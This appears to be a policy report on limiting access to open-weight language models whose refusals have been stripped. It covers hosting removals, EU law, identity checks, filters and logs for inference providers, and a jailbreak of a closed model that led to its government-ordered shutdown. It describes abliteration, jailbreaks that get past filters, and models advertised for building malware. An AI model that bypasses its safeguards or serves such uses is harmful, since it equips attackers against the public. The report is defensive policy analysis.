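In May 2025 Civitai, a site for image models, stopped hosting models that recreate real people's likenesses. This rule is based on a model's subject, and it avoids most of Gorwa and Veale's puzzle, since a moderator who recognises the person doesn't have to guess what users will do with the model. No equivalent rule exists for a language model that answers everything, because it has no particular subject.

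Ollama, a service that lets people install and start a model with a single command, has one family of unguarded models available by default in its library. 10a Labs found this family in 30% of the applications it collected from GitHub, and considers its inclusion in the library the main reason. Ollama appears in the instructions for 43% of the applications, while direct downloads from Hugging Face appear in 14%. If Hugging Face banned unguarded models and Ollama did not, application builders could still get them through the route they use most.

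### What platforms have removed

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models after changing its rule. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich, had collected data on the site's models and gave a journalist a list of the deleted ones. The journalist used the list to find thousands of them on Hugging Face, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports. They were still there more than a week later, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

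The five thousand copied models are at most a tenth of those Civitai deleted. The rest may have moved to less visible sites, and the copied models may have been the most popular ones, so Civitai's rule probably reduced use by much less than 90%. But it does seem to have made such models much scarcer on large public sites. Hugging Face could have made them scarcer still by enforcing its existing policy. According to ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*, that policy bans sexual content created without explicit consent, which many of the copied models were clearly intended to make.

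Hugging Face has also been slow to enforce this rule on its own machines, where it runs apps that users build with the models it stores. A platform can't see what people do with a model they have downloaded, but it could filter the output of an app it runs. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, gave the nine most popular image-editing apps as of 25 June 2026 an AI-generated picture of a woman and asked for a topless version. Seven produced one. Only 3% of the apps AI Forensics audited had any check on their output, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*.

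Enforcement against unguarded language models has been patchy too. In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. In November, Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1 Pro and another unguarded GLM-5.3, which refused only 7.5% of harmful requests in the uploader's own tests. Other uploaders were advertising models for cyberattacks just as openly. The creators of one said they had tested it by generating working keyloggers (programs that record what a victim types) and ransomware. Hugging Face did not respond to questions about why it had removed one such model and left the others.

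The October removal fits the policy's ban on content designed for breaking into systems, which on a plain reading also covers at least some of the models that stayed up. Perhaps nobody had reported them. Moderators may also have given their uploaders the benefit of the doubt, since companies pay people to attack their systems and that work is ordinarily called "offensive security". Hugging Face itself needed a model that refuses less during the July 2026 break-in, and used the open-weight GLM-5.2 in its defence after commercial models refused to help, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026).

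On 3 September 2026 the chip company Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy the hosting platform Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In mid-November the companies still expected to close the deal in the first half of 2027, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?*, though some reports describe it as complete. The US Justice Department is examining whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*).

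Jensen Huang, who has since resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, promised that Hugging Face would keep supporting open-weight models from every developer, and said Nvidia could help improve safety, among other things. Nvidia sells the chips that many people use to run these models, so it has a commercial reason to keep them easy to get.

### What a removal leaves behind

10a Labs counted 8,164 repackaged copies on Hugging Face. The three largest repackagers had made 2,905, 936 and 364 of them, so removing their copies would take down 4,205, or just over half of the total.

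| What Hugging Face deletes | Pages deleted | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| One prolific modifier's originals | 192 | About 1,800 copies of them made by other people |
| Every original | 3,471 | All 8,164 copies |
| The three largest repackagers' copies | 4,205 | 3,959 copies and all 3,471 originals |
| Every original and those three repackagers' copies | 7,676 | 3,959 copies |

Deleting the modifier's 192 originals would remove fewer than one in ten of the pages that carry those models. Most users would hardly notice, because the copies are the versions that run on ordinary computers. Deleting the three repackagers' copies would remove far more pages and take far fewer decisions, which is why 10a Labs calls repackaging the narrowest point in the supply.

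However, the table doesn't show how many models would become unavailable or how quickly people would replace what the platform deleted. Several repackagers may have converted the same original, so deleting one copy could leave another. In early 2026, people were uploading between 879 and 1,077 models a month of the kinds 10a Labs counted. At that rate, they would add 4,205 pages in about four to five months. Replacement would probably take longer if the largest repackagers were gone, because the biggest takes requests from the public and has partly automated the work. But 10a Labs counted more than a thousand repackagers, and any of them could build a similar system.

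The second-largest repackager's profile and all 936 of its copies disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data. 10a Labs doesn't say who removed them. It reports that copies of these models persist elsewhere, but not how many, or whether downloads fell. A follow-up count of those models would be the best available test of whether closing a large account works.

### What slower access achieves

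Removing a model can make it harder to get even if copies remain. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that doing so is very different from making the result available to everyone. Removal mostly stops people who wouldn't have searched for long: the curious, the impulsive, and beginners who would have installed whatever appeared first. They are less capable than professional criminals but far more numerous.

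The number of GitHub applications began to grow when models became easier to install, which suggests that some inconvenience would reduce use. This is only a correlation, though, and nobody seems to have measured how use changes after a platform removes a model.

Removal probably works best on the largest models, which also pose the greatest marginal risk. A 4-gigabyte model takes about five minutes to download at 100 megabits per second, and anyone can pass it on. Kimi K3, at about 1,400 gigabytes, would take about 31 hours at the same speed, and few sites will store and serve files that large for free. Few people can run them either. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* points out that an unguarded GLM-5.3 needs an enormous amount of computing power to run at a workable speed. Removal is less effective against a well-funded group,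 for which a day's download is no obstacle.

Even a short delay in access to these models could be useful. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cybersecurity, and removals delayed easy access to an unguarded version by one more month (an illustrative figure), defenders would have 14% to 25% longer to prepare. A platform would have to remove the model before many people had saved copies.

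Removing unguarded models from hosting platforms makes them harder to monitor. Researchers can count them on Hugging Face because uploaders label them and the site is public. If the models move to private channels, fewer people will find them, but nobody will have a good estimate of how many there are.

### What European law requires of a host

The Digital Services Act is the European Union's main law on companies that store or transmit other people's content. Hugging Face stores users' files and makes them public, so it almost certainly counts as a hosting service and an online platform under the Act. A host isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about. To keep this protection once it knows, it must act "expeditiously" to remove the content or disable access to it. If it doesn't, the courts decide what it might have to pay.

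The Act also requires hosts to let anyone send them an electronic notice that explains why content is illegal and where it is. The host is then treated as knowing about the content if a diligent host could recognise from the notice that it is illegal, without detailed legal analysis. The host must confirm receipt, decide in a timely and non-arbitrary way, and tell the sender the outcome. Platforms must give priority to notices from "trusted flaggers", organisations that a national regulator has approved for their expertise.

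These duties apply to *illegal* content, which the Act defines by reference to other EU and national laws. An uploaded model with child abuse images in its files would clearly qualify. A notice reporting only that the altered Alder never refuses would probably not oblige Hugging Face to do anything, because it identifies no law that the model breaks. If the EU or a member state banned the distribution of unguarded models, the same notice would start the removal process.

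The EU's Digital Services Act also protects uploaders. When a platform removes a model, lowers its visibility or closes an account, it must give the uploader a statement of reasons, even if the model was legal and only broke the platform's own rules. The uploader can complain to the platform free of charge and then go to a certified out-of-court body. Platforms must also enforce their terms diligently, objectively and proportionately. The uploader of the GLM-5.3 version that Hugging Face removed in October might therefore object that the platform left up other models advertised in much the same way. Platforms other than small companies must send their statements of reasons to a public EU database, which could eventually help researchers count removals.

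EU countries can't require hosts to monitor everything they store or to actively look for illegal activity, although hosts may choose to. The Act's stronger duties, including a yearly assessment of the risks a platform creates, apply only to platforms that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hugging Face reports 18 million users worldwide, though the Act also counts people who visit without an account.

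### Matching, labels and gates

Platforms could stop people from re-uploading a model by comparing new files with a list of those they have removed. Technology companies already share digital fingerprints of child abuse images and terrorist videos to block re-uploads. Scanning a whole platform is feasible. On 26 November 2026 a security researcher checked all 3,273,389 public models on Hugging Face for hidden malware and found five infected ones, which people had downloaded 2,428 times (Faisal, 2026, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*). Hugging Face disabled them, but a copy of one was still live on Ollama. Hugging Face also has a partner that scans uploads for malicious code and shows users the results before they download, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator.

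Malware is easier to find than missing refusals, because the malicious program is the same wherever it appears. A model's exact fingerprint changes if even one weight does, so matching fingerprints would miss all the repackaged versions. Tools that look for traces of a parent model could catch those, but they would raise many false alarms. 10a Labs counted about 12,360 unguarded models on Hugging Face, or 0.4% of the site's models. If a tool found all of them but also wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would flag about 45,000 models, and nearly three-quarters of the flags would be wrong. A platform could use such a tool to choose which models to test, but not to delete models automatically.

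Labelling unguarded models is easier than removing them. Hugging Face could require uploaders to declare that a model's safeguards have been removed or weakened, and to name its parent. It could then leave these models out of ordinary searches, and repackagers and inference providers could decide whether to handle them. Uploaders already label many of these models voluntarily because the label attracts users, but they would stop if it led to removal. The model that Hugging Face took down in October had its purpose in its name, while another unguarded version with a less specific name, from the same uploader, stayed up. Modifiers can easily learn from this to write vaguer descriptions. That would have some benefit, because casual users would find the models less easily, but so would moderators. Uploaders would probably answer more honestly if the label had mild consequences than if it led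 to a ban.

A platform could also restrict only the most capable unguarded models, requiring identification for altered versions of any model above a certain level. It would leave small ones alone, since thousands of similar models exist. It wouldn't have to test every upload, because an altered model is usually about as capable as its parent. Parent models already differ clearly in tests. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for known flaws in the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, close to the 56 for Anthropic's own Mythos model. On a harder test of taking control of a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never did, Tom's Hardware reported. Anthropic competes with the developers of all three models.

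For such a gate to work, Hugging Face would have to run it instead of leaving it to uploaders, and would need staff to decide who has a good reason for access. The gate would be a compromise between models that developers fully control and models with almost no restrictions. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped establish abliteration, has called for a middle way between the two, according to 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*. Catherine Flick, a professor who studies the ethics of technology, doubts that the benefits of unguarded models outweigh their risks.

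A capability gate's main weakness is that the unaltered model remains available to everyone. Anthropic got the original GLM-5.3 to comply with harmful requests in up to 92% of attempts without changing its weights. Anyone with enough computing power to run the model can also download the original and remove its refusals. A gate on altered versions would stop people who can run a large model but can't or won't alter one, and there may not be many of them. To stop the others, Hugging Face would also have to gate the original, against the wishes of a developer that chose to publish it and could host it elsewhere.

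## What can be required of companies that run unguarded models for customers?

Governments can require a company that runs an unguarded model for customers to identify those customers, screen and record their requests, or stop offering the model. These measures are not possible when someone runs a downloaded copy.

These duties matter most for models that few people can run at home. A compressed copy of Alder, the invented 70-billion-weight model, fits on a well-equipped desktop computer. GLM-5.3 has 753.3 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3*, an article by the Italian technology company noze. At 4 bits per weight, it fills about 377 gigabytes and would need five of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips just to store the weights. Most people who want to use it have to rent access from a company that can see their requests.

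Many users choose a smaller model. Z.AI also published a version of GLM-5.3 with 321.3 billion weights, which had nearly five times as many downloads as the full model by 2 September 2026. Even this smaller version needs about 161 gigabytes.

### Abliteration.ai and Venice.ai

On 31 August 2026, six days after Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights, the Palo Alto startup Abliteration.ai began selling access to a version with many of its safeguards removed, Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reports. The company keeps the altered weights private and runs the model for its customers, according to Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026).

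Abliteration.ai lists the customers it wants on its home page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*: security testers, teams that moderate online content, machine-learning researchers, people producing training data, and defence and government contractors. The company told reporters that some of the strongest early demand was for testing whether an attacker could push the kind of AI agents banks use into unauthorised actions.

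The company itself blocks very little. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that its models won't write text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm, and SC Media reports that the company is working on preventing violence. Business customers can also set their own rules through an optional control layer, which can allow, refuse, rewrite, redact or escalate each request. In one example on the home page, the layer approves a request for attack code aimed at a known software flaw because the customer's policy authorises such work. This arrangement suits a bank that wants to supervise its testers, but it does nothing to stop a criminal with an account, because he would set the rules himself.

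Abliteration.ai doesn't require standard identity verification, so payment details are probably the best evidence it has of who a customer is. Those details wouldn't identify someone using a stolen card, and the company also lets people try the model for free. Fame Systems reports that the company defends its policy by arguing that identity checks are bad at separating legitimate from abusive use and that access barriers could shut out smaller providers.

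Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called it alarming that US companies were selling access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, predicted a grey market in what are effectively jailbroken models. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compared models without refusals to sociopaths. The company's co-founder, who goes by Devon, replied that defenders need to model bad actors in order to "move as fast as possible". Security testers do need such models, but that doesn't justify selling to them without checking who they are, since a security firm can usually prove that it is one.

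Venice.ai is a larger business with a much wider range of models. When 10a Labs examined it, it offered 144, including mainstream closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and several advertised as uncensored. It had also commissioned its own unguarded model from the modifier whose models Ollama offers by default. That model has 24 billion weights and reportedly refuses 2.2% of requests. Venice.ai charged $0.20 per million tokens of input (a token is about three-quarters of a word).

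The important difference between the two companies is how easily customers can get the model's weights. Other people have reposted the model Venice.ai commissioned on Hugging Face 73 times, and at 4 bits per weight it takes up about 12 gigabytes, which a good gaming computer can handle. If a new law made Venice.ai check its customers' identities, they could keep using the same model at home, which would be much harder for Abliteration.ai's customers.

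Venice.ai may be easier to influence through its suppliers, because it also resells closed models. The developers of those models could make identity checks or filtering a condition of supply without waiting for a new law, if they cared enough to risk losing a sales channel. Among the 77 GitHub projects that use Venice.ai's service or its commissioned model, 10a Labs found at least one clone of WormGPT, a chatbot built for cybercrime.

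### Know-your-customer checks

Identity checks make a ban harder to evade and give the police a name, although Abliteration.ai is right that a passport doesn't reveal why somebody wants attack code. If a provider knows only a card number, a customer whose account is closed can open another within minutes. Checks would probably also deter people who would try something harmful only if they felt anonymous. They would work less well against criminals who buy stolen identities, and would miss an employee who misuses an employer's approved account.

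*A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argues against imposing such checks broadly. It relies largely on a comparison with banking. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, a rule any clerk can apply. Cybersecurity work has no equivalent threshold, so regulators would have to separate risky tasks from routine ones, and while fear of AI hacking is high they would probably count too many as risky. Companies might then avoid security work altogether. Cato would first try heavier penalties, better-funded enforcement and better security practice. It accepts that checks may make sense in narrow cases, such as early access to the most advanced systems for use in critical areas.

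This objection is stronger against checks on everyone who uses AI than against checks on customers of unguarded models. A law could cover any provider that offers a model that someone has deliberately altered to remove its refusals, so nobody would have to classify the customer's work. But a provider could avoid the law by offering an unaltered model that rarely refuses, such as GLM-5.2.

The expense of identity checks would fall mainly on small customers. One seller of unguarded models lets people start with $5 of credit. If a check cost $2 (an illustrative figure), it would add 40% to that first purchase but almost nothing to the price of a bank's large contract.

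A government could exempt customers who spend little, but that would exempt somebody who wants only one set of instructions. The Frankfurt seller charges $7.50 per million output tokens for its most expensive model, so $5 buys roughly 500,000 words if the requests are short. A spending threshold would work better against automated attacks on computer networks, which use far more text, though the cheapest of AISI's attempts on its simulated company network cost less than $5.

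The risk to privacy depends on what the provider stores along with the customer's name. Someone who uses an unguarded model to write erotic fiction, or to ask about a drug habit, could be badly hurt by a leak that linked their name to what they asked. A provider could reduce this risk by checking identity once and keeping no record of customers' requests. It would still know whom to ban if it caught misuse as it happened, but it could not find misuse by reviewing past requests.

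### Filters for dangerous requests

Removing a model's refusals doesn't affect a filter that the provider runs separately. Abliteration.ai already blocks two subjects, so it evidently has some way to filter, and a law could require it to block others.

Biology is the easier of the two obvious subjects to filter. Few people testing a bank's software need help making a pathogen more transmissible, so a filter for such requests would rarely get in their way. A provider could individually approve the few researchers who do need that help.

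Cyber requests are harder to filter, especially at a company that advertises to security testers, because many of its customers' ordinary requests are the kind a filter would look for. Suppose that one in every hundred requests for attack code comes from a criminal. A filter that blocked every such request would stop 99 legitimate ones for each criminal one. If the filter let through anyone who claimed to be a tester, criminals would make the same claim. Models' own refusals already have this weakness, as Tech Against Terrorism's pilot showed. A cyber filter will therefore probably need identity checks, so that the provider can switch it off for customers who have shown that they are testers.

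Running a filter is the least intrusive of the four duties, since the filter can check a request and then discard it. It adds to the computing bill because the filter is usually a model too and must process everything, but it can be far smaller than the model it protects. A provider may lose more money from customers leaving. After Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, many users complained that it refused harmless questions about cybersecurity and biology, and Gizmodo suggests that Abliteration.ai is targeting them. If one unguarded service added a crude filter, these users would switch to another.

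Changing providers is easy. Abliteration.ai advertises that customers can switch to it from OpenAI or Anthropic by changing one address in their code, and they could leave the same way. One routing service offers unguarded versions of GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from several providers through a single account, and automatically sends requests to another provider when one is unavailable. Someone could also split a harmful task into innocent-looking parts and send each to a different company, so that none of them would see the whole task. A company that runs a routing service can see all the parts sent through it, so a law on filtering should cover these companies as well as those that own or rent the machines.

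### Logs and incident reports

Some misuse becomes visible only over weeks. Fifty questions about growing bacteria from the same account, each building on the last, may be strong evidence of misuse, even if any one of them would be weak evidence. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* cites Anthropic's disclosure that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic could discover this, ban the accounts and report them partly because it ran the model itself.

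An inference provider can also read its customers' requests and the model's answers, but it can choose not to. For ordinary access, Abliteration.ai stores only operational metadata, not requests or answers. An investigator might learn from this metadata that an account was busy on the night of an attack, but not what its owner had asked for.

Storing exchanges is cheap, since a million of them at 10 kilobytes each would fill only 10 gigabytes. The main expense is paying people to examine suspicious accounts, which is a heavier burden for a startup than for Anthropic.

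This duty would reduce privacy more than the others, and much of the harm would fall on honest customers. A security firm that uses an unguarded model to test a bank sends it details of the bank's weaknesses. A complete log of those requests would show how to break into the bank, making it an obvious target for theft. Customers know this, which is one reason companies advertise that they keep nothing. The Frankfurt seller does store encrypted messages, but promises that customers can delete them with one click.

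A narrower duty would avoid some of this. The law could require providers to run a filter over all requests, keep only the flagged exchanges, and delete those after a fixed period unless someone opens an investigation. Providers would miss patterns of individually harmless requests, but a stolen log would be much less valuable. If they instead kept everything for at least 30 days, as in a hypothetical the Cato Institute uses to illustrate the burden, they would catch more of those patterns, but a theft would expose more secrets.

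Companies could be required to report incidents to a public body. A provider that bans a customer for planning an attack has no obvious reason to tell its competitors, which may then accept the same customer. The public body could warn them. The reports would also provide some evidence of how people misuse unguarded models; at present, such evidence comes mostly from developers of closed models. The duty would have to define an incident carefully, because a security-testing service that reported every request for malicious code would make the serious cases hard to find. Incident reporting would also be nearly useless without a minimum logging duty, because a provider that keeps no logs could truthfully report that it had seen nothing.

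### Refusing to serve certain models

A ban on serving particular models would affect everyone who depends on renting them, including legitimate customers. It would not require anyone to judge who a customer is or what a request means, and it would create no new records. A regulator could check compliance by opening an account and sending test requests, without seeing any weights.

The difficult part of a ban is choosing which models it covers. It could cover only altered versions of the most capable models, as a hosting platform's gate could, but both would then miss unaltered models that refuse few requests.

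Some developers already put conditions on large hosts. GLM-5.3's licence requires a company that sells access to the model to pass a security review by Z.AI if its group's revenue exceeds $10 billion over any twelve months, noze reports. Kimi K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with the model's developer, Moonshot AI, according to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026). These clauses cover the biggest cloud companies but not small startups. The biggest companies have the most to lose from selling an unguarded model and are probably the least likely to do so. Z.AI could have applied the review to anyone who sells an altered version, but its licence expressly lets people make and sell derivatives.

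On 20 July 2026, four days after Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, Axios reported that the Trump administration was considering a complete ban on Chinese open models. Officials soon distanced themselves from the report, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). A narrower idea was an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Some of the signatories sell hosting or the chips that hosts need. Sharma described the order as still under consideration in early September, and it doesn't appear to have been issued since.

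Making hosts liable would have been a powerful measure, because a company facing open-ended claims may drop a model before any court rules. But an order aimed at Chinese models would have been a poor way to target unguarded ones, because many come from developers elsewhere. 10a Labs traced 57% of the modified models it found to Western developers and 38% to Chinese ones, and Venice.ai's commissioned model comes from Mistral, a French company. The order would have covered a larger share of the most capable models than these figures suggest, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

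The order would have affected far more ordinary customers than criminals. SiliconANGLE reports that American businesses increasingly use Chinese models because they are cheap and good enough. If American hosts stopped offering them, some of these businesses would switch to American models. Others might buy access directly from Chinese developers, which would send their data to China and give American regulators less control.

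Foreign sellers would also make a ban on unguarded models less effective, though it is hard to tell by how much. The Frankfurt seller lists models with the same names as Abliteration.ai's. If it is reselling them, an American rule that closed the original service would cut off German customers too. If it runs its own copies, it would gain customers from the rule. European regulators could act against providers in the European Union, but a company could set up in a country whose government has no interest in regulating these models. Its customers would need only an internet connection and a way to pay.

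### Renting the machine instead of the model

Customers who want to avoid all four duties can rent computers from a cloud company and install an unguarded model themselves. The cloud company knows who is paying and how many chips they use, but it doesn't ordinarily read what they type into the model. Occasional users would find this expensive, since they would pay for at least five large chips by the hour even when they weren't using the model. An inference provider spreads that cost over many customers. Renting is more practical for an organised group that plans to use the machines most of the time.

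In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, and make their foreign resellers do the same. They would have had to collect each customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, means of payment and the IP addresses used to reach the account. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

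The identity checks were based on an order President Trump signed in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from renting American machines anonymously. The reports on training were based on President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Commerce took comments until late April 2024 but had not finished the rule when Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's order, which removed the basis for the reports. The 2021 order still supported the identity checks, but Commerce doesn't appear to have issued a final rule on them.

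The rule would have done little about a service like Abliteration.ai. It covered companies whose customers can run software they choose, whereas Abliteration.ai's customers send text to a model the company has chosen. If Abliteration.ai rents its machines from an American cloud company, the cloud company would only have had to establish that Abliteration.ai was American. The reports the rule required on AI concerned training, so running an unguarded model would not have triggered one.

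Requiring cloud companies to keep customers' details on file would have helped with a foreign group that rented American chips to run its own unguarded GLM-5.3. But the cloud company would have had no reason to suspect the group until someone traced an attack back to the company's machines. To identify such groups earlier, a new rule could require cloud companies to ask customers who rent enough chips for a very large model what they intend to run. Many businesses rent that much for ordinary work, and they would have to answer too. A customer could also lie, or rent the same chips from a company outside the United States.

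## What can be done when a closed model is jailbroken?

The developer of a closed model can respond to a jailbreak by patching the safeguards, suspending the accounts that use it, limiting who can use the model, or withdrawing the model altogether. In June 2026 the US government pushed Anthropic to withdraw a model altogether because of a jailbreak, while the two sides still disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was.

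### The developer's options

Developers usually patch a jailbreak by changing the filter and leaving the model as it is. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the filter therefore tends to unlock only these probably harmless requests. A wider margin makes jailbreaks less useful, but it also means refusing more legitimate customers.

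Fable 5's filters are meant to block requests for help making ransomware or sabotaging a water supply. They are also meant to block requests to write exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), though security testers write exploits every day. Anthropic says it will block such work until it has better ways to give access only to users it knows are legitimate.

Suspending an account affects far fewer people, but the developer first has to notice the misuse. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days partly to help it do so, and admits that the policy puts it at some disadvantage with customers. Suspension also leaves the jailbreak working for everyone else who knows it.

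The developer can instead limit the model to a smaller group. Anthropic had done this with Mythos 5 before the June dispute began, releasing it only to selected partners for defensive security work. The public had access to Fable 5, which shares the same underlying model but has strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 has fewer. A serious jailbreak of Fable 5 would therefore give the public some of the capabilities Anthropic had reserved for those partners.

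Withdrawing the model stops the jailbreak completely, but it also takes the model away from everyone else. This makes the most sense when a jailbreak is dangerous and the developer has no patch ready. Customers can often use an older model in the meantime, as Anthropic's customers did in June.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June 2026. It had told the government about the planned release several times, and the government had not objected, according to a source close to the company quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a jailbreak its researchers had found in Fable 5. At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning.

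Accounts of what happened on Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. These accounts may be compatible, since a company that thinks a jailbreak is trivial could well refuse to shut down its main product on 90 minutes' notice.

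At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access either model, and it threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

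Nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a jailbreak. The letter barred Anthropic from serving foreigners, and American criminals lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell its American customers from its foreign ones. A company that had already verified its customers' nationality could have obeyed the letter and kept serving every American who knew the jailbreak. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that AISI, which was testing the models, also lost access to them.

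Access returned in stages. On 26 June a second letter let certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 was still limited to approved US institutions in July, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

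By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. If the filter missed exactly 1% of attempts and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting past it at least once. Anthropic says the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker, and a hundred blocked attempts would be conspicuous to anyone monitoring the account. The new filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

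Anthropic also committed to give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell it quickly about significant jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary security standard for the industry. The first two commitments could help with future jailbreaks, because government testers may find jailbreaks before the public can use the model.

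### How serious was the jailbreak?

The technique got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to produce code showing how to exploit one of them. Sacks said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic called the technique narrow and said it exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart from other models.

Anthropic's main evidence is a comparison with weaker models. It reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this result, but an outside expert reached a similar view. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender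 would ask, and she thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the findings.

The government has published no technical evidence of its own. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call from Amazon. When members asked who had done the evaluation, Kessler pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers have tested both the old and new safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong.

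Part of the disagreement is about how to judge a jailbreak. Anthropic judged this one by its output, which other models could also produce. An administration official told Axios that other models didn't pose the same threat because they fell short of Mythos, which is a judgment about the abilities behind the safeguards. A harmless first result is only mildly reassuring if a jailbreak might unlock the model's other abilities, but nobody had shown that this one did. Anthropic said that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before its release without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. The public evidence therefore supports a quick patch much better than a worldwide shutdown.

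The government may have had another concern besides the jailbreak. The news site Semafor reported that the White House also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials hadn't raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. If this suspicion was one of the government's motives, patching Fable 5's filter would not have addressed it.

### Is answering a foreigner's prompt an export?

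Lutnick sent an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation. The department has regularly used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

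The letter relied on two provisions, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* One is a regulation on exports that could help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The other is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Both provisions apply only if something has been exported.

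Suppose a programmer in Canada asks Fable 5 to improve a contract template. The programmer receives a few paragraphs of text, while the weights stay on the company's servers. The export regulations also treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, so the question of whether the company has exported controlled technology arises even if the programmer is visiting Chicago.

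The Commerce Department's record suggests that neither case is an export. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department treated remote use of software as outside export controls if no technology or source code was transferred. In 2016 the department added that potential access to technology alone doesn't count as a release. Congress also seems to have thought the department lacked power over remote use. In January 2026 the House voted 369–22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department regulate remote access to controlled items, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill was still in Congress at the end of July and does not appear to have become law since.

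The government has two reasonable replies. The first is that a model's answer can itself be controlled technology. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, which include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. An answer that gave a foreigner such information could then be an export, however it reached them. This argument applies much better to a detailed answer about a controlled weapon than to a contract template. Lutnick's letter covered the two models as a whole, without distinguishing between kinds of answers or identifying any controlled item that the answers would help to build.

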